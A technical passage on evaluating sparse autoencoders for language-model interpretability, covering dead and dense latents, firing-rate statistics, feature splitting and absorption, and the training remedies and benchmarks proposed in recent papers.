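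Huang and colleagues found that rare latents became less stable as $k$ increased. Raising $k$ from 32 to 128 reduced the share of rare latents that stayed active from 64.5% to 49.7%, averaged over three dictionary widths, even though the mean squared error in the widest dictionary fell from 1.35 to 0.89. Part of the decline may occur because the measure at $k = 128$ includes weak activations that an SAE with $k = 32$ would have set to zero, and these are the easiest to lose. Changing the width made little difference to stability.

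An evaluator can record each active latent's distance from the cutoff and treat those close to it as unreliable. Huang and colleagues also used these distances to design a fix. During training, they penalised the SAE when a latent active on a text scored too low on a paraphrase of that text, relative to the latents just below the cutoff. On new texts, the share of rare latents that stayed active rose from 46.7% to 55.5%, with almost no change in reconstruction error. The fix did not help in Gemma 2 9B, where far fewer inputs had many latents close to the cutoff.

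## Finding latents that never fire or fire almost always

Counting how often each latent fires requires no labels and less compute than most other checks on an SAE. It identifies dead latents, which never fire on a large sample, and dense latents, which fire on a large share of it. An SAE with good average scores can still have both kinds. In one set of TopK SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, at least 80% of the latents were dead, yet these SAEs reconstructed activations better than others with fewer dead latents. The measured share of dead latents depends on the sample size, so published figures are often not comparable. Dense latents are harder to judge. Some carry real information, but researchers have explained fewer than half of them.

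### Counting firings

The evaluator runs the SAE on $N$ tokens and counts the number of tokens $n_i$ on which latent $i$ has an activation above zero. The estimated firing rate is $\hat{p}_i = n_i/N$. Rates vary by many orders of magnitude, so a histogram should show $\log_{10}\hat{p}_i$, with a separate bar for latents that never fired, because zero has no logarithm. The rates add up to the mean L0, so an SAE with 131,072 latents and a mean L0 of 32 has an average rate of one token in 4,096.

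Gao and colleagues drew this histogram from 15 million tokens and found a single peak, with the logarithms roughly normally distributed. In the earlier *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found instead that most latents of their very wide SAEs fell into a separate "ultralow density cluster". A later research note from Anthropic describes these latents as firing very rarely and having no obvious interpretation. Counting only latents that never fire would miss such a cluster, but it is easy to see in the histogram.

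A latent is usually called dead if it never fires and dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. The lowest firing rates in the histogram are imprecise because they are based on few firings. If firings are independent, a rate estimated from $n$ of them has a relative standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 10% for 100 firings and 50% for four.

### What a count of zero means

A latent with a true rate $p$ stays silent on $N$ independent tokens with probability $(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate compatible with silence at 95% confidence:

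$$p_{\max} = \frac{\ln 20}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

If a latent doesn't fire in ten million tokens, the upper bound on its firing rate is about three in ten million. A latent that fires on average once in ten million tokens would not fire at all in 37% of samples of that size.

This bound applies to one latent at a time. Among 100,000 latents that all fire at a rate of three in ten million, about 5,000 would be silent by chance. For a bound that covers all 131,072 latents of a dictionary at once, the evaluator must replace the 3 with $\ln(131{,}072/0.05) \approx 14.8$.

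Tokens from the same text are not independent, which weakens the bound further. A latent for chess openings might fire 20 times in an article about chess and never in thousands of other articles. Suppose the ten million tokens come from 10,000 texts of 1,000 tokens each. Silence then shows only that fewer than about three texts in 10,000 activate the latent. At 20 firings per text, the limit on its rate is

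$$\frac{3}{10{,}000} \times \frac{20}{1{,}000} = \frac{6}{1{,}000{,}000},$$

or 20 times the simple bound. The effective $N$ is the number of tokens divided by the average number of firings in a text where the latent fires at all. Nobody can measure that average for a silent latent, but the rarest live latents give an estimate. Short passages from many texts provide a larger effective $N$ than the same number of tokens from a few long texts.

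### Why published rates are not comparable

A hypothetical dictionary shows how much the sample size matters. Suppose the log firing rates of its latents follow a normal distribution, with a median rate of one in 100,000 and a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. Every latent fires eventually, so none is really dead.

| Independent tokens | Upper limit on a silent latent's rate | Share of latents that appear dead |
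|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 42% |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 13% |
| 10 million | 3 in 10 million | 2% |

Published definitions of a dead latent use different amounts and kinds of data. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead if it hasn't fired in ten million tokens. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used one million samples for SynthSAEBench and found that many of their "dead" latents fired occasionally. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* uses a window of 10,000 training steps, which it equates to between ten and fifty million tokens. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), which applies SAEs to medical text retrieval, counts a latent as dead if it never fires on the paper's training corpus or training queries. An evaluator comparing two SAEs should recount the dead latents in both on the same tokens.

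A latent that is silent on the sample may be dead, rare, or specific to text that the sample lacks. Running the SAE on a second sample of the same size identifies some of the rare latents. A latent with a firing rate of $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of tokens in the sample, has about a 63% chance of firing there. Running the SAE on its training data helps identify latents for text missing from the sample, such as a latent for Python code when the sample contains only news articles. The evaluator can also record the highest value each latent reaches before the threshold is applied. A latent that comes close to the threshold is more likely to be rare than one that stays far below it.

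### Why latents die

A latent that never fires has no effect on the reconstruction, so its encoder row and decoder direction get no gradient during training. It can recover only if other parameters change. The missing gradient keeps latents dead, but it doesn't explain why so many die.

*Feature Starvation* attributes dead latents to overlapping directions, which make the best sparse code under an L1 penalty unstable. An encoder with one linear layer would need very large weights to follow the code's abrupt changes. The paper argues that training instead pushes the affected latents below zero, where their gradient vanishes.

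Its proposed remedy, the adaptive elastic net (AEN), adds a penalty on squared activations, which makes the best code more stable. It also adjusts each latent's L1 penalty according to its recent activity. The researchers compared AEN with TopK on synthetic data with strongly overlapping directions and on two language models.

| Data | Approximate L0 | Dead, TopK | Explained variance, TopK | Dead, AEN | Explained variance, AEN |
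|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 16 | 97.7% | 0.470 | 40.9% | 0.507 |
| Pythia 70M | 16 | 2.3% | 0.680 | 6.6% | 0.632 |
| Pythia 70M | 32 | 13.9% | 0.760 | 1.3% | 0.719 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 88.0% | 0.505 | 55.4% | 0.199 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128 | 80.3% | 0.656 | 39.3% | 0.469 |

Few latents died in the synthetic test when directions were independent, which supports overlap as a cause. But TopK has no L1 penalty, so instability of the L1 solution cannot directly explain its dead latents. The paper suggests that in TopK, similar latents compete for the $k$ places and the same few are repeatedly selected. The paper's explanation of why AEN helps is also doubtful. It attributes the benefit to heavier penalties on highly active latents, but its formula gives those latents the *lightest* L1 penalties. The squared penalty may be what spreads activity across more latents.

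The Llama figures do not represent TopK SAEs as researchers normally train them. The SAEs were deliberately trained without the usual remedies for dead latents, and training used only about 400 million tokens. The paper acknowledges that some very specific latents may not have had enough data to become active.

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, found another cause, which is present before training starts. With the biases at zero, a latent's input splits into a constant part and a part that varies:

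$$w_i \cdot x = w_i \cdot \mu + w_i \cdot (x-\mu),$$

where $w_i$ is the encoder row and $\mu$ the mean activation. If $\mu$ is large, latents that point away from it receive a negative input on every token. Others receive a positive input but never reach the top $k$, because latents better aligned with $\mu$ always win.

Let $\gamma = \|\mu\|/\|\sigma\|$, where $\sigma$ contains the standard deviation of each entry of the activation. For random initial weights and roughly normal activations, the share of latents whose input is negative on all $N$ inputs is about

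$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad C = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This share also depends on the sample size. At $\gamma = 3$, it is 7.8% for 100,000 inputs and 4.2% for ten million. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, $\gamma$ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the share of latents that died this way and 0.89 with the share that lost the TopK competition.

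With identical settings, 72% of latents were dead for AlphaFold3, a protein-structure model, but almost none were for GPT-2. Simon and colleagues trained SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tested. A large mean is therefore probably a bigger problem for biological and vision models than for language models, but checking $\gamma$ takes so little compute that it can be done for any model.

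### Remedies

Bricken and colleagues used resampling, which periodically resets dead latents towards directions that the SAE reconstructs badly. Gao and colleagues instead added an auxiliary loss. During training, they take the dead latents with the highest values on each input, typically 512 of them, and train these to reconstruct the error $e$ that the live latents leave. If $\hat{e}$ is their reconstruction, the total loss is

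$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha\|e-\hat{e}\|_2^2,$$

with $\alpha$ typically $1/32$. This gives silent latents a gradient and adds about 10% to the cost of training. The researchers also started each encoder row parallel to its decoder direction. Without these measures, up to 90% of latents died in their tests. With them, only 7% were dead in their SAE with 16 million latents.

*Explanations that Transfer* also found that the auxiliary loss reduced dead latents, from 2,713 to 38 out of 9,216 at $k=64$, averaged over three training runs. But the loss cannot directly revive latents whose input is always negative, because it applies a ReLU to them too. On one layer of ESM3, a protein model, Simon and colleagues found that about 75% of latents were dead with ordinary training and 25% with the auxiliary loss. Almost none were dead when they initialised the decoder bias, which the encoder subtracts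 from its input, to the centre of the activations.

Centring does not help if nearly all the variance lies in a few directions. In the genomic model Evo1, four of 4,096 principal components carried 99% of the variance, and 73% of latents were dead at the start of training even after centring. Rescaling the components to equal variance solved the problem.

### How a mostly dead dictionary can reconstruct well

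An SAE with dead latents works like a narrower SAE, and reconstruction error falls only slowly as width increases. Gao and colleagues' formula for GPT-4 gives an error of 0.36 for about a million latents at $k=32$. If 90% of them were dead and the rest worked as well as an SAE of that smaller width, the error would be 0.43. This is a substantial loss, but an evaluator who saw only the 0.43 could not tell that most of the latents were dead.

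The Llama results are more extreme. At an L0 of about 128, the TopK SAE had about 26,000 live latents and the AEN SAE had about 80,000, yet TopK explained much more of the variance. As the long-tailed synthetic data showed, an SAE can miss many rare features with little effect on explained variance.

The loss is easier to detect when some of the features are known. For ESM3, Simon and colleagues counted how many of 187 biological concepts had a latent with an F1 above 0.7. An ordinary SAE with 8,192 latents captured 73 concepts, while a centred SAE with 2,048 latents captured 100.

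### What dense latents represent

Dense latents are few, but they make up a large share of all firings. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents with an L0 of 80, 100 latents that each fire on 20% of tokens are 0.6% of the dictionary but a quarter of the active latents on an average token. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind warn that average interpretability over randomly chosen latents can be misleading, since it hardly penalises an SAE for uninterpretable latents that fire often. An evaluator can also report an average that weights each latent's score by its firing rate.

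In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether dense latents come from the model or from SAE training. They removed the subspace spanned by an SAE's dense latents from the layer 25 activations of Gemma 2 2B, then trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had very few dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, dense latents still appeared. The result was the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. The number of dense latents levelled off after about 100,000 training steps, so longer training did not remove them.

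Many dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. Sun and colleagues measured this with the score

$$s_i = \max_{j\neq i}\; \cos(w_i,w_j)\,\cos(d_i,d_j),$$

which is close to 1 when both the encoder rows and the decoder directions are nearly opposite. (Two identical latents would also score 1, but the researchers found no such pairs.) Most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. Since activations cannot be negative, an SAE needs two latents for a quantity that varies in both directions, such as how early or late a token comes in the text.

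The researchers then used automatic tests to sort the dense latents of Gemma 2 2B into six kinds.

| Kind | What the latent tracks | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation above 0.4 in size |
| Context-binding | The current topic within a particular text | Over 75% of the changes caused by steering go towards the expected topic |
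| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the predicted token | Over 20% of the encoder row lies in ten such directions |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it most promotes or suppresses share a first letter |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | Word class predicts firing with an AUC above 0.75 (chance is 0.5) |
| PCA | The first principal component | Cosine similarity above 0.75 |

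The evidence varies in strength. One pair of nullspace latents correlated strongly with the uncertainty of the model's prediction, and removing their direction changed that uncertainty, but other nullspace latents had almost no effect. For context-binding latents, the researchers steered the model along each latent's direction and asked a language model to judge whether the continuation resembled texts that activate the latent. For the most successful pairs, the judge was undecided in 2–5% of cases with examples from the same text, but in 53–80% with examples from other texts. The latents may take on a different meaning in each text, or they may track something general that is hard to describe.

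The six kinds together cover less than half of the dense latents. Sun and colleagues suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

### Whether to remove dense latents

In GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that the less frequent latent of an opposite pair always seemed uninterpretable. They suggested that it cancelled its partner's false activations, and they called this a symptom of "optimization failure". But a latent can cancel its partner only if both fire on the same token, and *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop paper on dense latents, found that most pairs never fire together. An evaluator can check this for any pair by counting the tokens on which both latents fire. Two latents that fire independently on 20% and 15% of tokens should fire together on 3%.

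Some dense latents depend on the training settings. Gao and colleagues found many more of them in GPT-2 small at $k=512$, which is close to the activation's 768 dimensions. With so many active latents, an SAE can reconstruct well from a few hundred high-variance directions, so training does little to keep latents from firing often.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), Google's newer SAE collection, uses a penalty on frequent firing to suppress dense latents. A reader commenting on the post *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* objects that such latents may together describe a dense part of the activation. In that case, splitting them into rarer latents could improve interpretability scores while making the dictionary less faithful to the model.

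The retraining experiment supports this objection because it shows that something in the activations leads SAEs to learn dense latents, but it does not show that each dense latent is a feature. The workshop paper found that different training runs recover the same dense subspace but different latents within it, much as they do with latents that share the largest principal component. An evaluator should therefore examine dense latents as a group before calling any of them a feature or an error.

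### Live latents that track nothing

A latent can fire at a normal rate without tracking a feature. A latent with random encoder weights, like those in Korznikov and colleagues' frozen encoders, can fire at almost any rate, depending on its threshold. The auxiliary loss can also revive a latent without making it meaningful, because the loss rewards any direction that reduces the remaining error.

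A latent's firing rate also doesn't measure how strongly it fires. Gao and colleagues measure a latent's importance by its average squared activation, which approximates its effect on the reconstruction error. A latent that fires on 1% of tokens with a strength of 0.01 has an importance of 0.000001, while one that fires on only 0.01% of tokens with a strength of 5 has an importance of 0.0025.

Even a latent with a clear meaning can fire at a plausible rate and still miss many inputs. In the ten-input example, the latent for feature a fires on 80% of inputs in Dictionary A and 60% in Dictionary B, and neither rate looks wrong on its own.

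## Finding split and absorbed features

A latent can have a clear meaning and still miss inputs because other latents represent part of its feature. In feature splitting, a wide dictionary has several narrow latents where a smaller dictionary has one general latent. In feature absorption, the general latent remains but does not activate on some inputs, where a more specific latent adds the general latent's direction instead. As the ten-input example showed, absorption improves average scores. In one TopK SAE for Gemma 2 2B, it affected 41% of the tokens in a spelling test. Researchers first attributed absorption to features nested inside more general ones, but later results suggest that overlapping features are enough to cause it.

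### Useful and harmful splits

Chanin and colleagues found a harmless split in an SAE with about 16,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B. One latent fires on tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another on tokens that start with a capital "L". Combining the two gives a detector for "starts with L".

Splitting is a bigger problem when no small group of latents covers the general feature. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a "punctuation marks" latent that splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks. No latent then represents punctuation in general, although the language model may use that category.

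To find splits, an evaluator can list, for each latent in a narrow SAE, the latents in a wider SAE whose decoder directions have a high cosine similarity with its own. Suppose the general latent points along $\mathbf{a}$, and each specific latent adds its own direction with equal strength, where all these directions are perpendicular to $\mathbf{a}$ and to each other. Each specific latent then has a cosine of 0.71 with the general latent and 0.5 with each other specific latent. *C2R* (Jin, Wang et al., 2026) cites earlier evidence that split latents stay close to the latent they came from. But similarity only identifies candidates, because absorption can produce the same values. Dictionary B from the ten-input example shows absorption, and its combined latent also has a cosine of 0.71 with $\mathbf{a}$.

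Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, compared latents by the tokens they fire on instead of by their directions. They took the tokens that activate a first-letter latent in a TopK SAE with about 4,000 latents. In an SAE with about 65,000 latents, they counted a latent as a fragment if at least half of the tokens it fires on were in that set. At an L0 of 40, the median was 579 fragments per letter, which covered 75% of the original latent's tokens. At an L0 of 640, the median was 39,400, or 60% of the larger SAE's latents. That second count means little, probably because the original latent fires on so many tokens that most latents in the larger SAE qualify.

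With labelled inputs, a probe gives a more direct test. A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations, and a *k*-sparse probe uses only $k$ latents. Chanin and colleagues increase $k$ one at a time and count a split whenever the extra latent raises F1 by more than 0.03. For the letter L, the second latent added about 0.08 and each later one less than 0.01. A simple calculation gives similar gains. A latent with perfect precision and a recall of 0.85 has an F1 of 0.92, so a second latent that covers all the tokens the first misses adds 0.08. One that covers only another 2% of the tokens adds about 0.01.

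The threshold can stop the search too early when the pieces are small. If 50 latents each cover 2% of a feature with perfect precision, the gain first falls below 0.03 when the ninth is added. The evaluator would then count a split into eight latents, which together cover only 16% of the feature. The evaluator should report the recall of the selected group as well as its size.

### Why sparsity rewards absorption

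Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the training loss for a parent feature $f_1$ and a child feature $f_2$ that never occurs without it. The features have perpendicular directions of length 1 and a strength of 1. A parameter $\delta$ sets the degree of absorption, from 0 (none, as in Dictionary A) to 1 (full, as in Dictionary B):

$$w_1 = f_1 - \delta f_2, \quad w_2 = f_2, \qquad d_1 = f_1, \quad d_2 = f_2 + \delta f_1,$$

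where $w_i$ are the encoder rows and $d_i$ the decoder directions. If only the parent is present, the first latent activates at 1 and the second stays silent. If both are present, the first activates at $1-\delta$ and the second at 1, which gives

$$(1-\delta)f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2 .$$

The reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$. If $p_{10}$ is the probability that only the parent feature is active and $p_{11}$ is the probability that both features are active, the average L1 penalty is $p_{10} + (2-\delta)\,p_{11}$. This penalty falls as $\delta$ rises, so training moves towards full absorption.

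In the proof, $d_2$ can become longer than 1. An L1 SAE with fixed-length directions doesn't allow this, so its second latent would have to activate at $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ instead. The total activation on an input with both features is then $1-\delta+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which still falls from 2 to 1.41 as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1.

The number of active latents falls from two to one only at $\delta = 1$. In a TopK SAE, therefore, only full absorption frees a place among the $k$ active latents for another feature, which reduces the error. Chanin and colleagues found clear absorption in a BatchTopK SAE trained on 12 synthetic features, although its loss had no L1 term.

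In the paper's simplest experiment, an SAE with four latents learned four independent features perfectly. When one feature occurred only together with another, the SAE learned the equivalent of Dictionary B for that pair but still learned the two unrelated features correctly.

Absorption was partial when the parent's strength varied. With the child present and the parent at a strength of 1.0, the parent's latent activated at 0.22. At 0.9 it activated at 0.12, and at 0.75 it did not activate. The child's latent always adds about the same amount of the parent's direction, so the parent's latent supplies only the rest. An evaluator who counts any activation above zero as a hit would overlook this kind of absorption.

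The proof also assumes that the child never occurs alone. If it does, its latent adds the parent's direction when the parent is absent, and this error offsets some of the saving. When Chanin and colleagues let 5% of the child's occurrences happen without the parent, the parent's latent activated at 0.67 on inputs with both features, compared with 1.00 when the parent was alone.

A sparsity penalty can also favour the general latent over the specific ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, analyse inputs that contain $k$ children of the same parent, each with its own component of strength $\alpha$. A single latent for the shared direction leaves a squared error of $\alpha^2 k$. Using $k$ child latents leaves no error but needs $k-1$ more active latents. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per active latent, the shared latent is cheaper when

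$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

For two children with $\alpha = 0.5$, the boundary is 0.5. The formula predicted the switch to within 15% in all 30 synthetic settings. HiPACE calls this absorption too, but here the SAE loses the distinctions between the children instead of leaving gaps in the parent's latent.

### The first-letter test

Chanin and colleagues measured absorption in language models using spelling, where the labels are certain. They took single tokens made of English letters and put each one after a few examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T". They recorded the activation at the token and trained a logistic-regression probe for each letter on 80% of the tokens, keeping 20% for testing. The weights of the S probe give a direction for "starts with S", and the tokens it classifies correctly are those where the activation contains that information.

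The evaluator next finds the letter's main latents, which are the best single latent in a sparse probe and any others that raise F1 by more than 0.03. The evaluator then collects the test tokens that the full probe classifies correctly but on which no main latent fires.

For each missed token, the evaluator estimates how much the model's answer would change if each active latent were set to zero. The measure is the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other 25. The SAE's reconstruction error stays in the activation throughout, so that only the latent changes. The token counts as absorbed if the most important latent meets two conditions: its decoder direction has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe direction, and its effect exceeds that of the next latent by at least 1.0. The result for each letter is

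$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{absorbed tokens}}{\text{tokens the probe classifies correctly}} .$$

If the probe is right on 1,000 tokens, the main latents miss 200 of them, and 60 of those meet the conditions, then the miss rate is 20% and the absorption rate is 6%.

The token "short" shows what the test detects. An SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B has a latent for words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it does not activate on "short". Instead, a latent for variants of the word "short" activates. Its cosine with the probe direction for "starts with S" is only 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it activates about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of that direction. Removing it changed the answer score by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect above 0.5. After only its component along the probe direction was removed, removing the rest had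 no significant effect. The model therefore used that small component to spell the word.

A search for similar decoder directions could easily miss this latent. Most absorbing latents that Chanin and colleagues detected had a cosine similarity with the probe direction of between 0.05 and 0.15.

According to Chanin and colleagues, the exact thresholds matter little. For example, any required lead between 0.5 and 3.0 should work as well as 1.0. The test is conservative because it ignores main latents that fire weakly and cases where several latents share the absorption. It also fails after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the first letter to the position where it outputs its answer, so removing a latent at the original token has little effect.

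### Results by width and sparsity

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including L1 and TopK designs on other models. Absorption rates were higher in wider SAEs and in those with lower L0.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues measured the same pattern in 36 SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using 168,964 tokens. They replaced the removal step with a simpler requirement that the absorbing latent supply at least 40% of the activation's component along the probe direction. The table shows four of their TopK SAEs. A "narrow latent" is any latent, other than the main ones, with at least half of its tokens in the letter.

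| | 4,000 latents, L0 40 | 65,000 latents, L0 40 | 65,000 latents, L0 160 | 65,000 latents, L0 640 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorbed tokens | 4% | 41% | 3% | 0% |
| Chance that the main latent fires when a narrow latent does | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Main latent's precision | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Main latent's F1 | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.19 |

At an L0 of 40, the wider SAE absorbed ten times as many tokens as the narrower one. Raising its L0 to 160 nearly eliminated absorption but halved the main latent's precision. At an L0 of 640, the main latent for one letter fired on at least half of the tokens for each of about nine letters. An absorption rate of zero therefore doesn't show on its own that a latent tracks its letter well, since a latent that fires on almost every token would also have a rate near zero.

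The absorbed share in the table counts every token equally. When each letter counts equally instead, the rate for the wide TopK SAEs was 22–32% at L0 values of 20 to 40, so letters with many tokens had higher rates. ReLU SAEs never exceeded 7.8%, but this low rate can also be misleading. With an L0 below about 50, their main latents fired on only 9–70% of a letter's tokens and no other latent took over on the rest, so these SAEs had no proper letter latent for others to absorb.

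### Partial and shared absorption

Karvonen and colleagues revised the test for SAEBench after finding that main latents often fire weakly and that several latents often share the absorption. In some SAEs, most cases were of these kinds. Their version measures contributions along the probe direction $p$, a vector of length 1. Let $M$ be the total contribution of the main latents and $A$ that of the absorbing ones:

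$$M = \sum_{i \in \text{main}} z_i\, d_i \cdot p, \qquad A = \sum_{i \in \text{absorbing}} z_i\, d_i \cdot p .$$

If the probe classifies the token correctly and $M$ is smaller than the activation's own component $x \cdot p$, the token's score is $A/(A+M)$. Otherwise it is 0. For example, if the activation's component is 10, the main latent supplies 4, and two others supply 3 and 2, then the score is $5/(5+4) \approx 0.56$. The original test would not count this token because the main latent fires. The revised test also works at every layer, because it no longer depends on the model's answer.

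The score depends on which latents count as absorbing. The settings listed for SAEBench count every latent except the main one that makes a positive contribution, however small. Suppose the main latent supplies 9.5 out of 10, and ten unrelated latents supply 0.1 each. The score is $1/10.5 = 0.095$, although the main latent is nearly perfect. If the main latent supplied 10.1, the score would be 0. Low scores are therefore hard to interpret on their own, and comparisons are safer between SAEs with similar L0.

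*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports the average fractional score separately from full absorption, which requires the main latents to be inactive and a single latent to supply at least 40% of the component. Differences between such measures may explain why Karvonen and colleagues ranked ReLU SAEs last on absorption, while Zhang, Lin and colleagues found lower rates in ReLU than in TopK SAEs. An evaluator should state which measure a figure uses. SAEBench's plots show one minus the score, so higher values mean *less* absorption.

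Despite these differences, the effects of width and sparsity are consistent. Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption got worse as they widened SAEs from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, except in Matryoshka SAEs, where it changed little. A higher L0 reduced absorption.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues also tried a version without a probe, which counts a token as absorbed if a narrow latent for the letter fires and no main latent does. Across TopK SAEs, its results correlated at 0.975 with those of the probe version. But in a ReLU SAE with 65,000 latents, its absorption rate was 3%, compared with 12% for the probe version, so it is better suited to ranking TopK SAEs than to estimating rates in other designs.

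### Overlapping features

In the standard account, a child feature such as "short" implies a parent feature such as "starts with S", and the child's latent absorbs the parent. Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested this on 7,067 absorbing latents. They called a latent nested if at least 70% of the tokens that activate it also activate the main latent, and none of the absorbing latents met this threshold.

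This result contradicts the standard account less than it seems to, because full absorption keeps the main latent from firing on the inputs where the absorbing latent fires. In Dictionary B, the two latents never fire together, although one feature implies the other. Comparing the absorbing latents with the letter itself gives stronger evidence. About half of the tokens that activated them did not start with that letter, so whatever these latents track does not imply the letter.

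In the TopK SAE with 4,000 latents, for example, the main latent for S missed 682 test tokens. Other latents absorbed 486 of these, and one of them absorbed 306. That latent fires on the letter sequence "st" anywhere in a token, including "estanding", "isStatic" and "RestController". Only 56% of its tokens start with S. The features "starts with S" and "contains st" overlap, but neither includes the other.

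Chanin and colleagues' experiment with imperfect co-occurrence had already shown that absorption doesn't require strict nesting, but its child feature still occurred with the parent 95% of the time. The "st" latent completely suppresses the main latent even though its association with the parent feature is much weaker. Its decoder direction has a cosine of 0.476 with the probe for S, so on "RestController" it adds a "starts with S" component that other latents must cancel, unless the activation already contains some of that component.

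Absorption also involves many more latents than the example of "short" suggests. In the TopK SAE with 65,000 latents and an L0 of 40, each letter had about 79 absorbing latents, and 26 of them accounted for half of the absorbed tokens. Adding two or three latents to the main one would therefore recover few of the missed tokens. Many of the absorbing latents activate on a word and its translations, such as "home", "hogar" and "hjem".

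The mechanism in TopK SAEs may differ from the proof's. At full absorption, the proof gives the parent's encoder row a negative component along the child's direction, so the two rows have a cosine of −0.71. In the trained SAEs, these rows were nearly perpendicular. At $k = 20$, the main latent received a positive input on 85–96% of the tokens where only a narrow latent fired, versus 2–12% for a random latent. It did not fire because other latents had higher values. With $k$ at 80 or more, its median rank on such tokens was between 500 and 2,900, so a slightly larger $k$ would not have made it fire.

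The share of a letter's tokens that the main latents miss is a poor measure of absorption by itself. Across the 36 SAEs, its correlation with the absorption rate was only 0.15. The correlation was 0.95 when Zhang, Lin and colleagues counted only misses on which another latent associated with the letter fired, partly because absorption requires another latent to fire. The first correlation was low mainly because the ReLU SAEs with a low L0 miss many tokens without absorbing them, so the miss rate may agree better with the absorption rate within a single SAE design.

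These results mean an evaluator cannot predict absorption from a list of subcategories. Someone checking a latent for "animal" would probably test "dog" and "horse", but a latent for "things on a farm" could also cause the "animal" latent to miss inputs. It is safer to start from the missed inputs and look at every latent that supplies the missing direction on them.

### Remedies and their costs

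Matryoshka SAEs discourage absorption by requiring the early latents to reconstruct inputs without the later ones. Suppose the nested sizes in the ten-input example are one and two, and the latent for $\mathbf{a}$ comes first. On its own, that latent leaves a mean squared error of 0.2 in Dictionary A, because $\mathbf{b}$ is missing from two inputs. The error is 0.4 in Dictionary B, because the latent doesn't fire on those two inputs. The additional loss term is therefore 0.2 lower for Dictionary A.

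This advantage can disappear under a tight limit on active latents. If the SAE may use only 0.8 latents per input on average, Dictionary A's error with both latents is also 0.2, so the two dictionaries tie. Nesting also gives no protection when the parent and child are in the same group, since every reconstruction then includes both or neither.

In a synthetic test with nested features, Bussmann and colleagues found that a standard SAE absorbed parent features into their children, while a Matryoshka SAE of the same width did not. Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs also had the least absorption on Gemma 2 2B, though their reconstruction was somewhat worse than that of TopK and BatchTopK SAEs.

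Jin and colleagues keep the ordinary reconstruction loss and add a penalty on pairs of similar latents. Let $Z_i$ be the list of latent $i$'s activations over a training batch, let $j(i)$ be the latent with the most similar decoder direction, and let $\rho_i$ be their cosine, with negative values set to zero. The penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{C2R}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \rho_i^2\,\big(\|Z_i\|_2 + \|Z_{j(i)}\|_2\big) .$$

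The L1 penalty adds up activations input by input, which favours absorption. Taking the norm over the whole batch can reverse this. In the ten-input example, the two norms add up to $\sqrt{8}+\sqrt{2} = 4.24$ for Dictionary A and $\sqrt{6}+\sqrt{4} = 4.45$ for Dictionary B. The factor $\rho_i^2$ widens the gap, because it is 0 for A's perpendicular directions and 0.5 for B's.

The norms alone would not eliminate absorption. Jin and colleagues show that their sum increases with absorption only above a level that depends on how strongly the parent's activations outweigh the child's. At the median ratio they measured, this level is about 10%. Below it, a little more absorption *lowers* the sum, so removing the remaining absorption depends on $\rho_i^2$. That factor is small for pairs with nearly perpendicular directions, and many latents like the one for "short" may belong to such pairs.

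The researchers trained each design five times on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and $k = 100$. OrtSAE, an earlier design, penalises similar decoder directions regardless of how strongly the latents activate. Zeroing the activation causes KL divergence, and the KL score is the share of that divergence avoided by using the SAE's reconstruction instead. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

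| Design | Absorption | Main latents per letter | KL score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 1.10 | 0.9621 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 ± 0.020 | 1.06 | 0.9615 |
| C2R | 0.066 ± 0.019 | 1.04 | 0.9628 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 ± 0.007 | 1.07 | 0.9597 |

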